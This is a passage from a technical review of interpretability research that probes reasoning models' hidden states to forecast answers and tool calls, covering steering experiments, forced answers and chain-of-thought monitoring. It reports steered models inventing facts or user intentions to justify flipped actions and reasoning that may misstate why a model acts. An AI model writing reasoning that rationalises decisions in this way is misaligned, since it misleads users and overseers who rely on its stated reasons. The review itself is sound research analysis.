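A real probe can get worse on average as the reasoning proceeds, because it may read only one token. The tool-call probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning. Averaged over trajectories, thinking can't make the outcome less predictable from the prefix, although they suggest that it introduces uncertainty. The model can still use the earlier hidden states when it writes the next token, so the dip shows that the information is stored at other tokens, or in a form that this probe can't extract from the token it reads.

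The martingale property also provides a test for other kinds of forecast. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to beliefs stated in a model's text, by checking whether a stated belief predicts how that belief later changes. If beliefs tend to move further in their initial direction, this indicates entrenchment. True outcome probabilities pass the test by construction, but resampled estimates can fail it because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one.

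### What the prefix cannot reveal

Some facts about a trajectory depend on what the model writes later. One is what Subhnil and colleagues call the best reachable value. For a trajectory that ends in a wrong answer, this is the highest probability of a correct answer at the current point or any later one. They use it to find the step after which a trajectory can no longer recover. Their second proposition is that a probe can predict this value exactly only if the prefix already determines it, regardless of the probe's training labels or loss.

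For example, suppose the probability of a correct answer is 0.5, and the next sentence will move it to 0.8 or 0.2, where it will stay until the model answers. The best reachable value is 0.8 if the probability rises and 0.5 if it falls, and nothing in the prefix shows which will happen. If the probability instead stays at 0.5 until the model answers, the best reachable value is certain to be 0.5, even though the answer is uncertain. An uncertain answer is therefore not enough for the limit to apply. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how much the best reachable value varies given the prefix, so the size of the limit in practice is unknown.

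The same reasoning applies to commitment, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define as the point after which one answer's probability stays at 80% or above. When an answer's probability first reaches 80%, there is still a one-in-five chance that the trajectory will end in a different answer and the probability will fall back, so we can tell only in hindsight whether that point was the moment of commitment.

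### When these limits fail

All of these results assume that trajectories and continuations come from the same sampling procedure. If changing the temperature moves an outcome's probability from 0.60 to 0.66, a perfect probe for one setting will disagree with resampling at the other by six percentage points. In the extreme case of greedy decoding, a probe trained on greedy outcomes should forecast 1 for the answer 9.8 at the fork in the physics example, and it would predict greedy runs better than the resampled probability of 0.65. The curve of resampled probabilities along a greedy path is also not a martingale.

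Selecting trajectories by how they end also breaks the martingale property, as the proof by Bachmann and colleagues implies. Suppose V, the probability of some outcome, moves from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. Its average after the move is still 0.5 across all trajectories, but 0.82 across those that end in that outcome.

The optimality argument requires the probe to use only information from the prefix. If the probe's input includes later parts of the trajectory, it may contain the answer, and the Brier score can then fall to zero, well below the floor. Researchers can safely read the prefix's hidden states from a finished trajectory, but later information leaks in if the probe combines those states with hidden states from after the cut, or if researchers rescale them using an average over the whole trajectory.

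Measuring position as a fraction of total length causes a less obvious leak. Suppose every trajectory begins with the same sentence. Half then call a tool in the second sentence and stop. The other half express a doubt in the second sentence and end without a call in the fourth. The probability of a call is 0.5 after the first sentence and 0 after the doubt. The halfway point is the end of the first sentence in short trajectories and the end of the second in long ones, so the choice of axis alone makes the average curve fall from 0.5 at the start to 0.25 halfway, then return to 0.5 at the end.

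A probe trained at those halfway points would encounter the first sentence only in trajectories that end in a call. It would learn to forecast 1 there and would score better than the true probability of 0.5 on test data prepared in the same way. It would fail in live use, when no one yet knows where halfway is. Esakkiraja and colleagues also measured positions within the reasoning as percentages. The dip they found still can't mean that information was lost, because the text at 10% of a trajectory includes all the text at 5%, which itself includes the prompt.

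### Where a real gap can come from

If the probe and the outcome curve still disagree after the noise correction, there are several possible reasons.

| Source | How it arises | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading position | The relevant information is at another token or layer | Pool over tokens and try other layers |
| Form of the probe | The information is there, but a linear probe can't extract it | Train a more flexible probe |
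| Training data | The probe saw too few prompts, or prompts of a different kind | Add prompts similar to the test prompts |
| Calibration | The probe ranks prefixes well but its values are off | Recalibrate on separate trajectories |
| Sampling settings | Continuations use a different temperature or length limit from the labelled runs | Resample with the original settings |
| Outcome labels | Different rules extract the answer for the probe and for the curve | Apply one rule to both |
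| Later text | The probe's input depends on what follows the prefix | Compute every input from the prefix alone |

Poor token choice, an overly simple probe, too little training data and poor calibration can only make a probe worse than V. Mismatched settings or labels, or access to later text, can also make it look better than V. If a probe forecasts new runs significantly better than a well-estimated outcome probability, that is evidence of a flaw in the comparison. One mismatch that is easy to overlook occurs in the experiments of Subhnil and colleagues, where each set of continuations includes one greedy run. With eight continuations and a true sampled success rate of 0.1, the expected estimate is about 0.09 if the greedy run fails and 0.21 if it succeeds. The noise correction doesn't remove either error.

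## Outcomes readable before any reasoning is written

If a probe can forecast a model's final answer or action from its activations before any reasoning is written, the reasoning may only justify a choice already made. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report successful forecasts of this kind, and some draw that conclusion. But such probes can only tell prompts apart, so what a high score means depends on how the prompts differ.

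### From predicting success to predicting the answer

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict if its reasoning will succeed. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve problems from three mathematics datasets at temperature 0, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that guessing would score 50%. A small neural network predicted success from the hidden state before any reasoning was written, with 60% to 76.4% accuracy. As a text baseline, BERT, an older language model, reached 53.5% to 69.1% from the prompt alone.

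The probe beat BERT on all six combinations of model and collection, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 problems in each test set, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest margins could be due to chance. A probe can forecast success by detecting which problems are hard, without any information about which answer the model will give.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, forecast the answer itself. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models reason step by step when asked, but they lack the training that reasoning models receive. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, or whether a conclusion followed from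 its premises.

For each task, Cox and colleagues took 500 training questions and separately averaged the hidden states that preceded "yes" answers and those that preceded "no" answers. The probe scores a new question by how closely its hidden state points in the direction of the difference between the two averages. They shuffled the answer options, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

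They also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For 50 correctly answered questions per model and task, they replaced the reasoning with "..." or with a version that GPT-5 edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the ranges across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by "..." | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
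| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the anachronism task, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning was written, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach it. But misleading reasoning reversed the answer more than half the time, so an answer that is predictable in advance can still change in response to later text.

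The probe also tracked the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right when it reasoned, so its answers often differed from the correct ones, but the probe still predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988.

Cox and colleagues attribute the lower probe scores on logical deduction to models working out the answer in their written reasoning. Reasoning did raise accuracy most on that task. However, the "..." test complicates this explanation, because Qwen 2.5 3B gave the same answer without its reasoning in all 50 cases, even though the probe scored only 0.69. The model may have computed the answer after the last prompt token, when it had to give one, or stored it in a form that this simple probe could not extract.

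### Forecasting and steering tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues asked the same question about the actions of reasoning models, using two benchmarks. When2Call tests whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it cannot help. The second benchmark, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits.

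Esakkiraja and colleagues found that probing the pre-reasoning state gave an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. When they converted the forecasts to "call" or "no call", the pre-reasoning probe agreed with the end-of-reasoning probe over 80% of the time. The later probe matched the actual action almost perfectly, so the early one predicted the wrong action in up to about a fifth of trajectories.

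They then used steering to test whether the signal affects the action. They computed a vector by subtracting the average pre-reasoning state of trajectories without a tool call from the average of those with one. To induce calls, they added multiples of this vector to the hidden states at one layer, both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. To suppress calls, they subtracted the multiples instead. Each test used 100 examples held out from training the probe and computing the vector. The table shows the share of actions that flipped at the strongest setting.

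| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives a slightly wider range, 7% to 79%. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no actions, so the effect was specific to the direction. But a readable outcome was not always easy to change. For GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, tripling the strength barely changed the suppression rate, which stayed at about 10%.

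The reasoning often changed to fit the new action. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered texts. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two agreed on the category of 58 of the trajectories in which steering had induced a call. They labeled 53 of these as cases where the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. In the Baby Shark example, the steered model wrote that it could only change the volume, then set the volume to 100.

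Suppression more often produced hesitation. When one user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.9992. The unsteered model made the call, but the steered model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, treated the missing state as a problem, and asked for more details. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning often rationalises a flipped decision and that visible reasoning may mislead readers about why a model acts.

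### Needing a tool and calling one

A probe could also forecast tool calls by detecting whether a task needs a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Their 2,250 test tasks ranged from simple sums to arithmetic with trillions, and from famous facts to facts about invented entities. A linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

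The score stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 within each of the three difficulty levels, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may still rely on surface signs of difficulty. The models did not consistently act on the information the probe used. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured this mismatch in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a tool as necessary for a problem if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. They offered each model a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions. The models either skipped a tool they needed or called one they didn't need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of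 the factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of those where it did not.

Linear probes could often predict, before the model responded, both whether a call was needed and whether the model would make one, though they predicted need less well on factual questions. In the late layers at the last prompt token, the two probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles, so moving a hidden state along one would barely change the other probe's prediction. Cheng and colleagues take this to explain why the model can recognise that a call is needed and still not make one. Their explanation may largely restate the mismatch between need and action, because loosely related labels tend to produce probes with different directions.

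In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call when the need probe predicted that the model needed one, and blocked the call otherwise. This reduced mismatches by 35% to 77% on the two models they tested, which is clearer evidence that the need signal was available but unused. A hidden state can therefore contain accurate and useful information that doesn't control what the model does.

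The action signal in this study is also easier to explain than one that precedes long reasoning, because the call, if the model made one, was the next thing it wrote. A model computes its next-token scores almost directly from the last layer's hidden state, so a linear probe near that point should be able to read the action. Steering along the action direction corrected 66% to 100% of mismatched actions, which is unsurprising when the vector acts so close to the choice.

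### The argument that the model decides first

The claim that a model decides first and reasons afterwards rests on four premises:

1. The outcome is readable from the pre-reasoning state.
2. The signal is more than a property of the input.
3. The signal influences the outcome in ordinary runs.
4. The text written later does not move the outcome probability.

The claim that outcomes are readable before the model writes any reasoning has the strongest support. Cox and colleagues show this for answers on three of their four tasks, and Esakkiraja and colleagues show it for tool calls. Afzal and colleagues and Sun and colleagues give only indirect support, because they forecast success and need instead of the model's choice.

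The model's activations before reasoning are computed entirely from the prompt, so a probe may predict the model's choice from them by detecting features of the request that tend to accompany one choice or the other, even if the model has not yet worked out its choice. Such features are easy to find in the tool-call data. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and the BFCL test takes its solvable and unsolvable requests from different collections. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues compared their probes with a text baseline.

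In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) applied stricter controls. They had Qwen3-8B read synthetic group conversations and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The opportunities to speak came in several families, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept. A probe trained on all the data could learn to tell opportunities to speak from background dialogue, so they also tested within families, where the conversations were more alike. They chose the layer without using the test data and compared the probe with a text baseline built from word frequencies.

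With these controls, the pre-reasoning probe reached an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the text baseline, a difference about as large as the variation between test splits. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision immediately. On that version, the probe reached 0.997 at the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline, so the method could detect a decision when the model was about to state one.

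Before the reasoning model began reasoning, its internal state did contain information about the conversation. A probe correctly identified which of five kinds of contribution was missing in about 51% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. The model seems to have represented the situation before it represented what to do about it. However, the analysis at successive points in the reasoning used only 196 examples and could have missed a weak early signal. Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal beyond the text baseline when they used complete conversations instead of the short reconstructed ones in the main test.

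The main evidence for influence in ordinary runs is steering, which changes the run it is meant to explain. Cheng and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their need probe found information that the models often failed to use.

None of these studies reports a resampling test of whether later text leaves the probability of its forecast outcome unchanged. Cheng and colleagues ran each question ten times, but they did so to find out whether the model could answer without a tool. A direct test would be to resample each prompt perhaps 100 times. If 97% of a prompt's runs ended the same way, the martingale result would imply that later text could rarely change the outcome probability much.

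If the runs were sampled, high AUROCs are some indirect evidence that the prompt determines the answer. The anachronism and social runs were sampled at temperature 0.7, and their scores of about 0.99 or above mean that the prompt determined most answers. But an ideal probe could still score 0.99 if 14% of prompts were equally likely to produce either answer, and the reasoning could matter most on those prompts.

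Mendi and Bent's training records contain something close to a resampling test. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B produced eight runs per prompt at temperature 0.8. For about 15 in 16 prompts, all eight runs received the same reward, which normally means they made the same decision. So the prompt seems to have nearly determined many decisions that the controlled probe could hardly predict. This could happen if the model makes the decision while reasoning but reliably reaches the same one each time.

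In a later training run that sampled each prompt 16 times at temperature 1.0, only about three prompts in 16 got the same reward for all 16 samples. Larger groups alone cannot explain the drop. These figures are rough because training changes the model, but they suggest that whether a decision counts as settled depends heavily on the sampling settings.

Other experiments show that text supplied by researchers can change an outcome. Misleading reasoning reversed many answers in the study by Cox and colleagues. Sun and colleagues began the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, depending on their probe's forecast. This cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. These experiments don't show how often a model's own reasoning has such an effect, because the model might rarely write those sentences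 itself.

No study here tests all four premises on the same model and task. The near-perfect answer forecasts come from models without special reasoning training, and the strictest text controls come from a study without steering. Combining these results into one argument assumes that they carry over between settings.

### What steering can and cannot show

Steering can show that a direction is able to change an outcome, but researchers need a control vector because any large disturbance may damage a model's reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a model reduced to guessing would flip half of its correct answers. An earlier version of *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox and colleagues, reported that steering flipped answers in over 50% of cases, a rate that means little without a control. For all five models, the probe direction flipped more answers than random vectors of the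 same length.

The strength of the steering makes it harder to draw conclusions about ordinary runs. The steering vector is the difference between two averages, so adding it once would move the average no-call state onto the average call state. Esakkiraja and colleagues multiplied it by 4 to 12 in most tests, and by up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. Cox and colleagues used multipliers up to 20. Steering this strong can move hidden states well outside the range that normal prompts produce, and may create a tendency that the unsteered model did not use.

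Steering Qwen3-4B along the direction by four times the natural difference changed only 6% to 16% of its actions when it reasoned. This suggests that ordinary differences along the direction have little effect by themselves. However, the model may store the same information in other directions or layers, in which case steering one direction would understate the information's influence.

Another difficulty is that both groups computed their vectors from the pre-reasoning state but added them at every token the model wrote. The vector could have acted only at the end, when the model chose its answer or action, without altering any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the intervention before the final answer.

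Cox and colleagues offer evidence that steering changes more than the final answer. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In another, it correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that statement implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing premises requires intact reasoning, and that a conclusion contradicting correct premises must come from a process that bypasses the written reasoning. But the limes example could just as well come from the steering vector acting directly on the answer tokens. They also classified 200 flipped responses twice to check their judge, and the first pass labeled 108 as incoherent reasoning, with both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. Damage to the model's reasoning is therefore probably part of the effect.

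A model that normally decides as it writes could also produce rationalised reasoning. Suppose the direction represents whether the available tools fit the request. Adding it at every token would make the model process each step as though they did fit, so it would write reasons for calling one. The text would look like a justification of an earlier decision, even though adding the direction had changed the information the model was reasoning from.

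A flip also shows only that two single runs differed, one with the vector and one without. The same flip could occur whether the vector raises the probability of a tool call from 0.4 to 0.6 or from 0.01 to 0.99. Resampling with and without the vector would measure the change in probability.

Results may differ for reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors. They suggest that such models depend more on the reasoning text, though the steering method may work poorly on this model.

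A more direct test of whether the signal normally influences the outcome would remove the signal instead of adding to it. Researchers could replace each prompt's value along the direction with the average across prompts, only at the last prompt token, and then resample the endings. The model uses the signal at that token if the outcome probabilities move towards their average, but not if they stay the same.

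## Readings during the reasoning: probes, forced answers and the written text

Once a model starts reasoning, runs of the same prompt no longer share the same hidden states, and researchers can track how the forecast for a single run changes. Besides probes and resampling, they use two methods that take less compute. They can stop the model and make it answer, or give the text so far to a second model and ask it to predict the first model's final answer.

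### What a forced answer measures

Bulut credits Lanham and colleagues with introducing forced answers in 2023. Researchers take a prefix of the model's reasoning and add the marker that ends its thinking, then the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". On a multiple-choice question, the next-token probabilities of the option letters then give a probability for each option in a single step. These probabilities are different from the outcome probability, which describes the answer the model would reach if it continued undisturbed.

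Suppose a model is partway through a physics question. Its rough result matches option B, but it hasn't yet checked the units, which it nearly always does. If forced to answer now, it chooses B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.2. If it continues, it usually finds a mistake, and 80 of 100 continuations end in C. Both readings are accurate, so a probe trained on final answers should put C at 0.8, while one trained on forced answers should put B at 0.7. If C is correct, stopping here cuts the chance of a right answer from 80% to 20%.

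In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) prove that the gap between the two probabilities equals the average change still to come in the forced-answer probability. The two must agree when the trajectory ends, so in the example the forced probability of C has to rise by an average of 0.6 by then. A curve of forced answers can have a predictable trend like this, unlike an outcome curve, which is a martingale.

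Zhou and colleagues also produced such gaps on purpose. They took 90 prefixes at which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model already gave the right forced answer to a mathematics problem. They then inserted a sentence saying that the model had made an error and that the answer should be some wrong value. Only 32.2% of forced answers right after this sentence were correct, but 93.6% of full continuations from the same point were correct, compared with 94.4% without the sentence.

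The gap also occurs without tampering. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 500 mathematics problems after the first tenth. On 70% of the problems, at least six of eight continuations were correct, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Another asked for the square root of a function applied four times. The correct answer was 256, but the forced answer was 4, a value from partway through the calculation.

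Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can output it. But the model's full runs solved 82% of the problems, so, as with flat outcome curves, it may instead work out the answer reliably in the continuation. Replacing 30% of the tokens in these early prefixes with random ones lowered the success rate by only 2.8 points. Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but it fits the simpler explanation equally well.

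### How much the written text moves the forced answer

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) tested what the reasoning text contributes to the answer. The study cut each reasoning trace from five open-weight models at every tenth of its length and recorded the forced answer at each cut. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. On GPQA-Diamond, the models answered 31% to 42% of questions correctly with no reasoning and 49% to 73% with the full trace.

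A longer prefix might help merely because it is longer or looks like reasoning, so Ballon and colleagues replaced it with other text of the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, across both sets of questions.

| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
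| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Most of the gain therefore comes from the content of the reasoning. But on 7% to 11% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, the forced answer was right with no reasoning and wrong after the full reasoning.

Ballon and colleagues also gave one model's prefixes to another model, using only prefixes at which the original model's forced answer was wrong. After a fifth of the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the new model was right in 21% to 34% of cases if it had to answer at once and in 43% to 68% if it could continue. After four fifths, the ranges were 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%, respectively. A forced answer can therefore badly understate a model's chance of recovering from a flawed start. These continuations don't measure the original model's outcome probability, because a different model wrote them.

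Forced answers also depend on how researchers ask for them. Qwen3-8B seemed to get worse in the last tenth of its reasoning. Ballon and colleagues traced this to the model often putting its answer in a mathematical box, which biased the forced letter towards A. The gap that Wang and Zhu measured was 39 to 45 points when their added text opened such a box and 56 to 94 points with other wordings. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models keep reasoning in the answer section after researchers cut their thinking short.

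A model may also copy an answer from the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%. So if a small model's text has just mentioned B, a forced answer of B may mostly repeat the text.

### Forced answers before any reasoning

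Researchers can also force an answer before any reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much the reasoning changes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict news events with answers of a few words. The model answered each question ten times with an empty thinking block and ten times with normal reasoning. The forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from a different news source. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by 1.9 points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

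The study concludes that the model has mostly fixed its forecasts before it reasons. The 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how often free runs agree with each other. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the share of runs giving a question's most common answer fell from 66% at temperature 0.2 to 30% at temperature 2, and the study used temperature 1. Some of the disagreement between forced and free answers may therefore be ordinary sampling variation. The gain in accuracy may also be small simply because many of these questions depend on facts that the prompt doesn't contain and that reasoning can't supply.

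### *Reasoning Theater*: three readings side by side

Boppana and colleagues compared a probe, a forced answer and a text monitor at the same points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from a corrected version of MMLU, which relies more on recall. Each method predicted the letter the model would finally choose. The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and gave the answer the text indicated, or "N/A" if there was none.

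On MMLU, the attention probes and the forced answers were much more accurate than the monitor early in the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's probe averaged 68% without retraining, compared with 88% on MMLU, and the accuracy of all three methods started low and rose together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. They measured this by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the other methods' accuracy.

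| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate is an average difference between slopes. If position runs from 0 to 1 and the monitor improves faster throughout, this average is the gap between the probe and the monitor at the start minus the gap at the end. A rate of 0.417 means that the gap shrank by about 42 points. A rate near zero means that the gap stayed the same size, which could happen even if the probe were always well ahead. So the 0.012 for GPQA-Diamond shows that R1's text and hidden states became informative at similar speeds, but it doesn't show that they were equally informative.

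The monitor's instructions also widen the early gap, because Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Another strong model could often predict R1's answer to an easy recall question just by answering it. Their comparison has no text baseline that does this, so although it shows that R1's written reasoning had not yet indicated the answer, the answer may still have been easy to predict without the hidden states.

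The probe and the forced answers did not always agree. In two smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became worse at predicting the final answer in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may rely too heavily on the calculation under way. In the physics example, too, the forced answer reflects the rough result, while the final answer reflects the check that follows.

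Boppana and colleagues also looked at inflection points, where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 R1 trajectories on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These trajectories had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, and the others had 4.5. The researchers write in the abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's forecast, but this is too strong, because the steadily confident trajectories still had about half as many per step. The timing of inflection points showed no consistent pattern either. Reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's forecast for R1 on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond.

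The probe's prediction can stay the same throughout the reasoning or change partway through. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in B before R1 wrote anything, and it hardly changed while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe reached 90% confidence in B partway through the reasoning. At step 38, R1 brought up a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. This was one of the one in ten cases in which a calibrated probe should be wrong at 90% confidence.

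### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to look for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each trajectory after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the probability of the answer's first token. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence i with the largest rise in this probability, p_i − p_(i−1), where p_i is the probability after sentence i.

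Every trajectory has a largest rise, so the evidence that models settle suddenly is how much that rise stands out. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Probabilities clustered near their starting and final levels, with few in between. Boundaries came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, depending on the questions, and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B.

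Scalena and colleagues selected their trajectories, dropping those in which the model was already right without reasoning and those in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This excluded the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found most of the performative reasoning. The boundary may also often be the sentence in which the model states its result, and Garcia's experiments show that a stated answer can strongly affect a forced one.

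Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems and forced an answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72% respectively. The earlier text matters more, but the later text has some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

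Finding the boundary with forced answers takes an extra reading for every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to find it from hidden states. The probe reads the most recent sentences and classifies the current state as no guess, a temporary guess or the final guess. On held-out MATH-500 problems, it was better at detecting that a model had passed the boundary than at locating the boundary. The detection rate was 92% for GPT-OSS-20B, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for Gemma 4 26B. This rate seems to count any signal after the boundary, however late, because detections, early signals and misses together make up roughly all trajectories. The probe picked out the exact sentence in 27%, 4% and 15% of trajectories, respectively, and the median delay ranged from 9% to 30% of the reasoning.

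### Stopping early

If later text rarely changes the answer, a system can save computation by stopping the reasoning once a probe's confidence is high. Boppana and colleagues stopped at a confidence threshold and returned the probe's prediction. Scalena and colleagues stopped when their probe indicated a final guess, then forced the model to answer. The table gives accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy with full reasoning.

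| Model and questions | Rule for stopping | Reasoning saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | Probe confidence | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | Probe confidence | 33% | 101% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | Probe confidence | 61% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | Probe confidence | 26% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | One final-guess signal | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | Five signals in a row | 26% | 98% |

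The savings reported in the abstracts are higher. *Reasoning Theater* gives up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, but the R1 figures above, which Boppana and colleagues obtained at a 95% confidence threshold, are probably a better guide to MMLU. Scalena and colleagues give a maximum of 55% in their abstract but 35% in their conclusion. Their probe trained on MATH-500 saved only 6% on logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The forecasting study used how widely the forced pass spread its probability over answers to decide, before any reasoning, whether the model should reason at all. This saved 30% to 47% of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

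Stopping once the forced answer has stopped changing can still lower accuracy. *VERS* (2026) counts an answer as settled when four forced answers in a row agree. On 387 questions, returning the settled answer was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model continue. Closing the thinking section and letting the model write its answer normally lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, perhaps because the model could still do some reasoning while writing the answer. With this second method, the loss rose to 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong, so the model was correcting some errors in the remaining text.

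Stopping early could also raise accuracy by keeping a model from abandoning a correct answer, but Zhou and colleagues found that the possible gain was small. A rule that used the correct answers to stop each trajectory at its best point raised accuracy by 1.8 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter one. None of the practical rules they tested improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

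They also explain why long reasoning can look harmful. Accuracy among the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished trajectories fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The trajectories still running at 4,096 tokens had improved by 20.0 points, but those that finished before then were mostly correct, and removing them lowered the average by 24.4 points.

### Is the remaining text only a performance?

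Boppana and colleagues use "performative" for a mismatch between the written reasoning and the model's apparent internal state, and they say they do not mean to ascribe deception. Despite what the word suggests, the remaining text can still matter, because it may check an answer that was recoverable earlier. Suppose a model's draft answer is right 95% of the time and its check catches and corrects every mistake. The check would leave the answer unchanged in 95% of trajectories, and each of these would look performative, but removing the check would lower accuracy from 100% to 95%.

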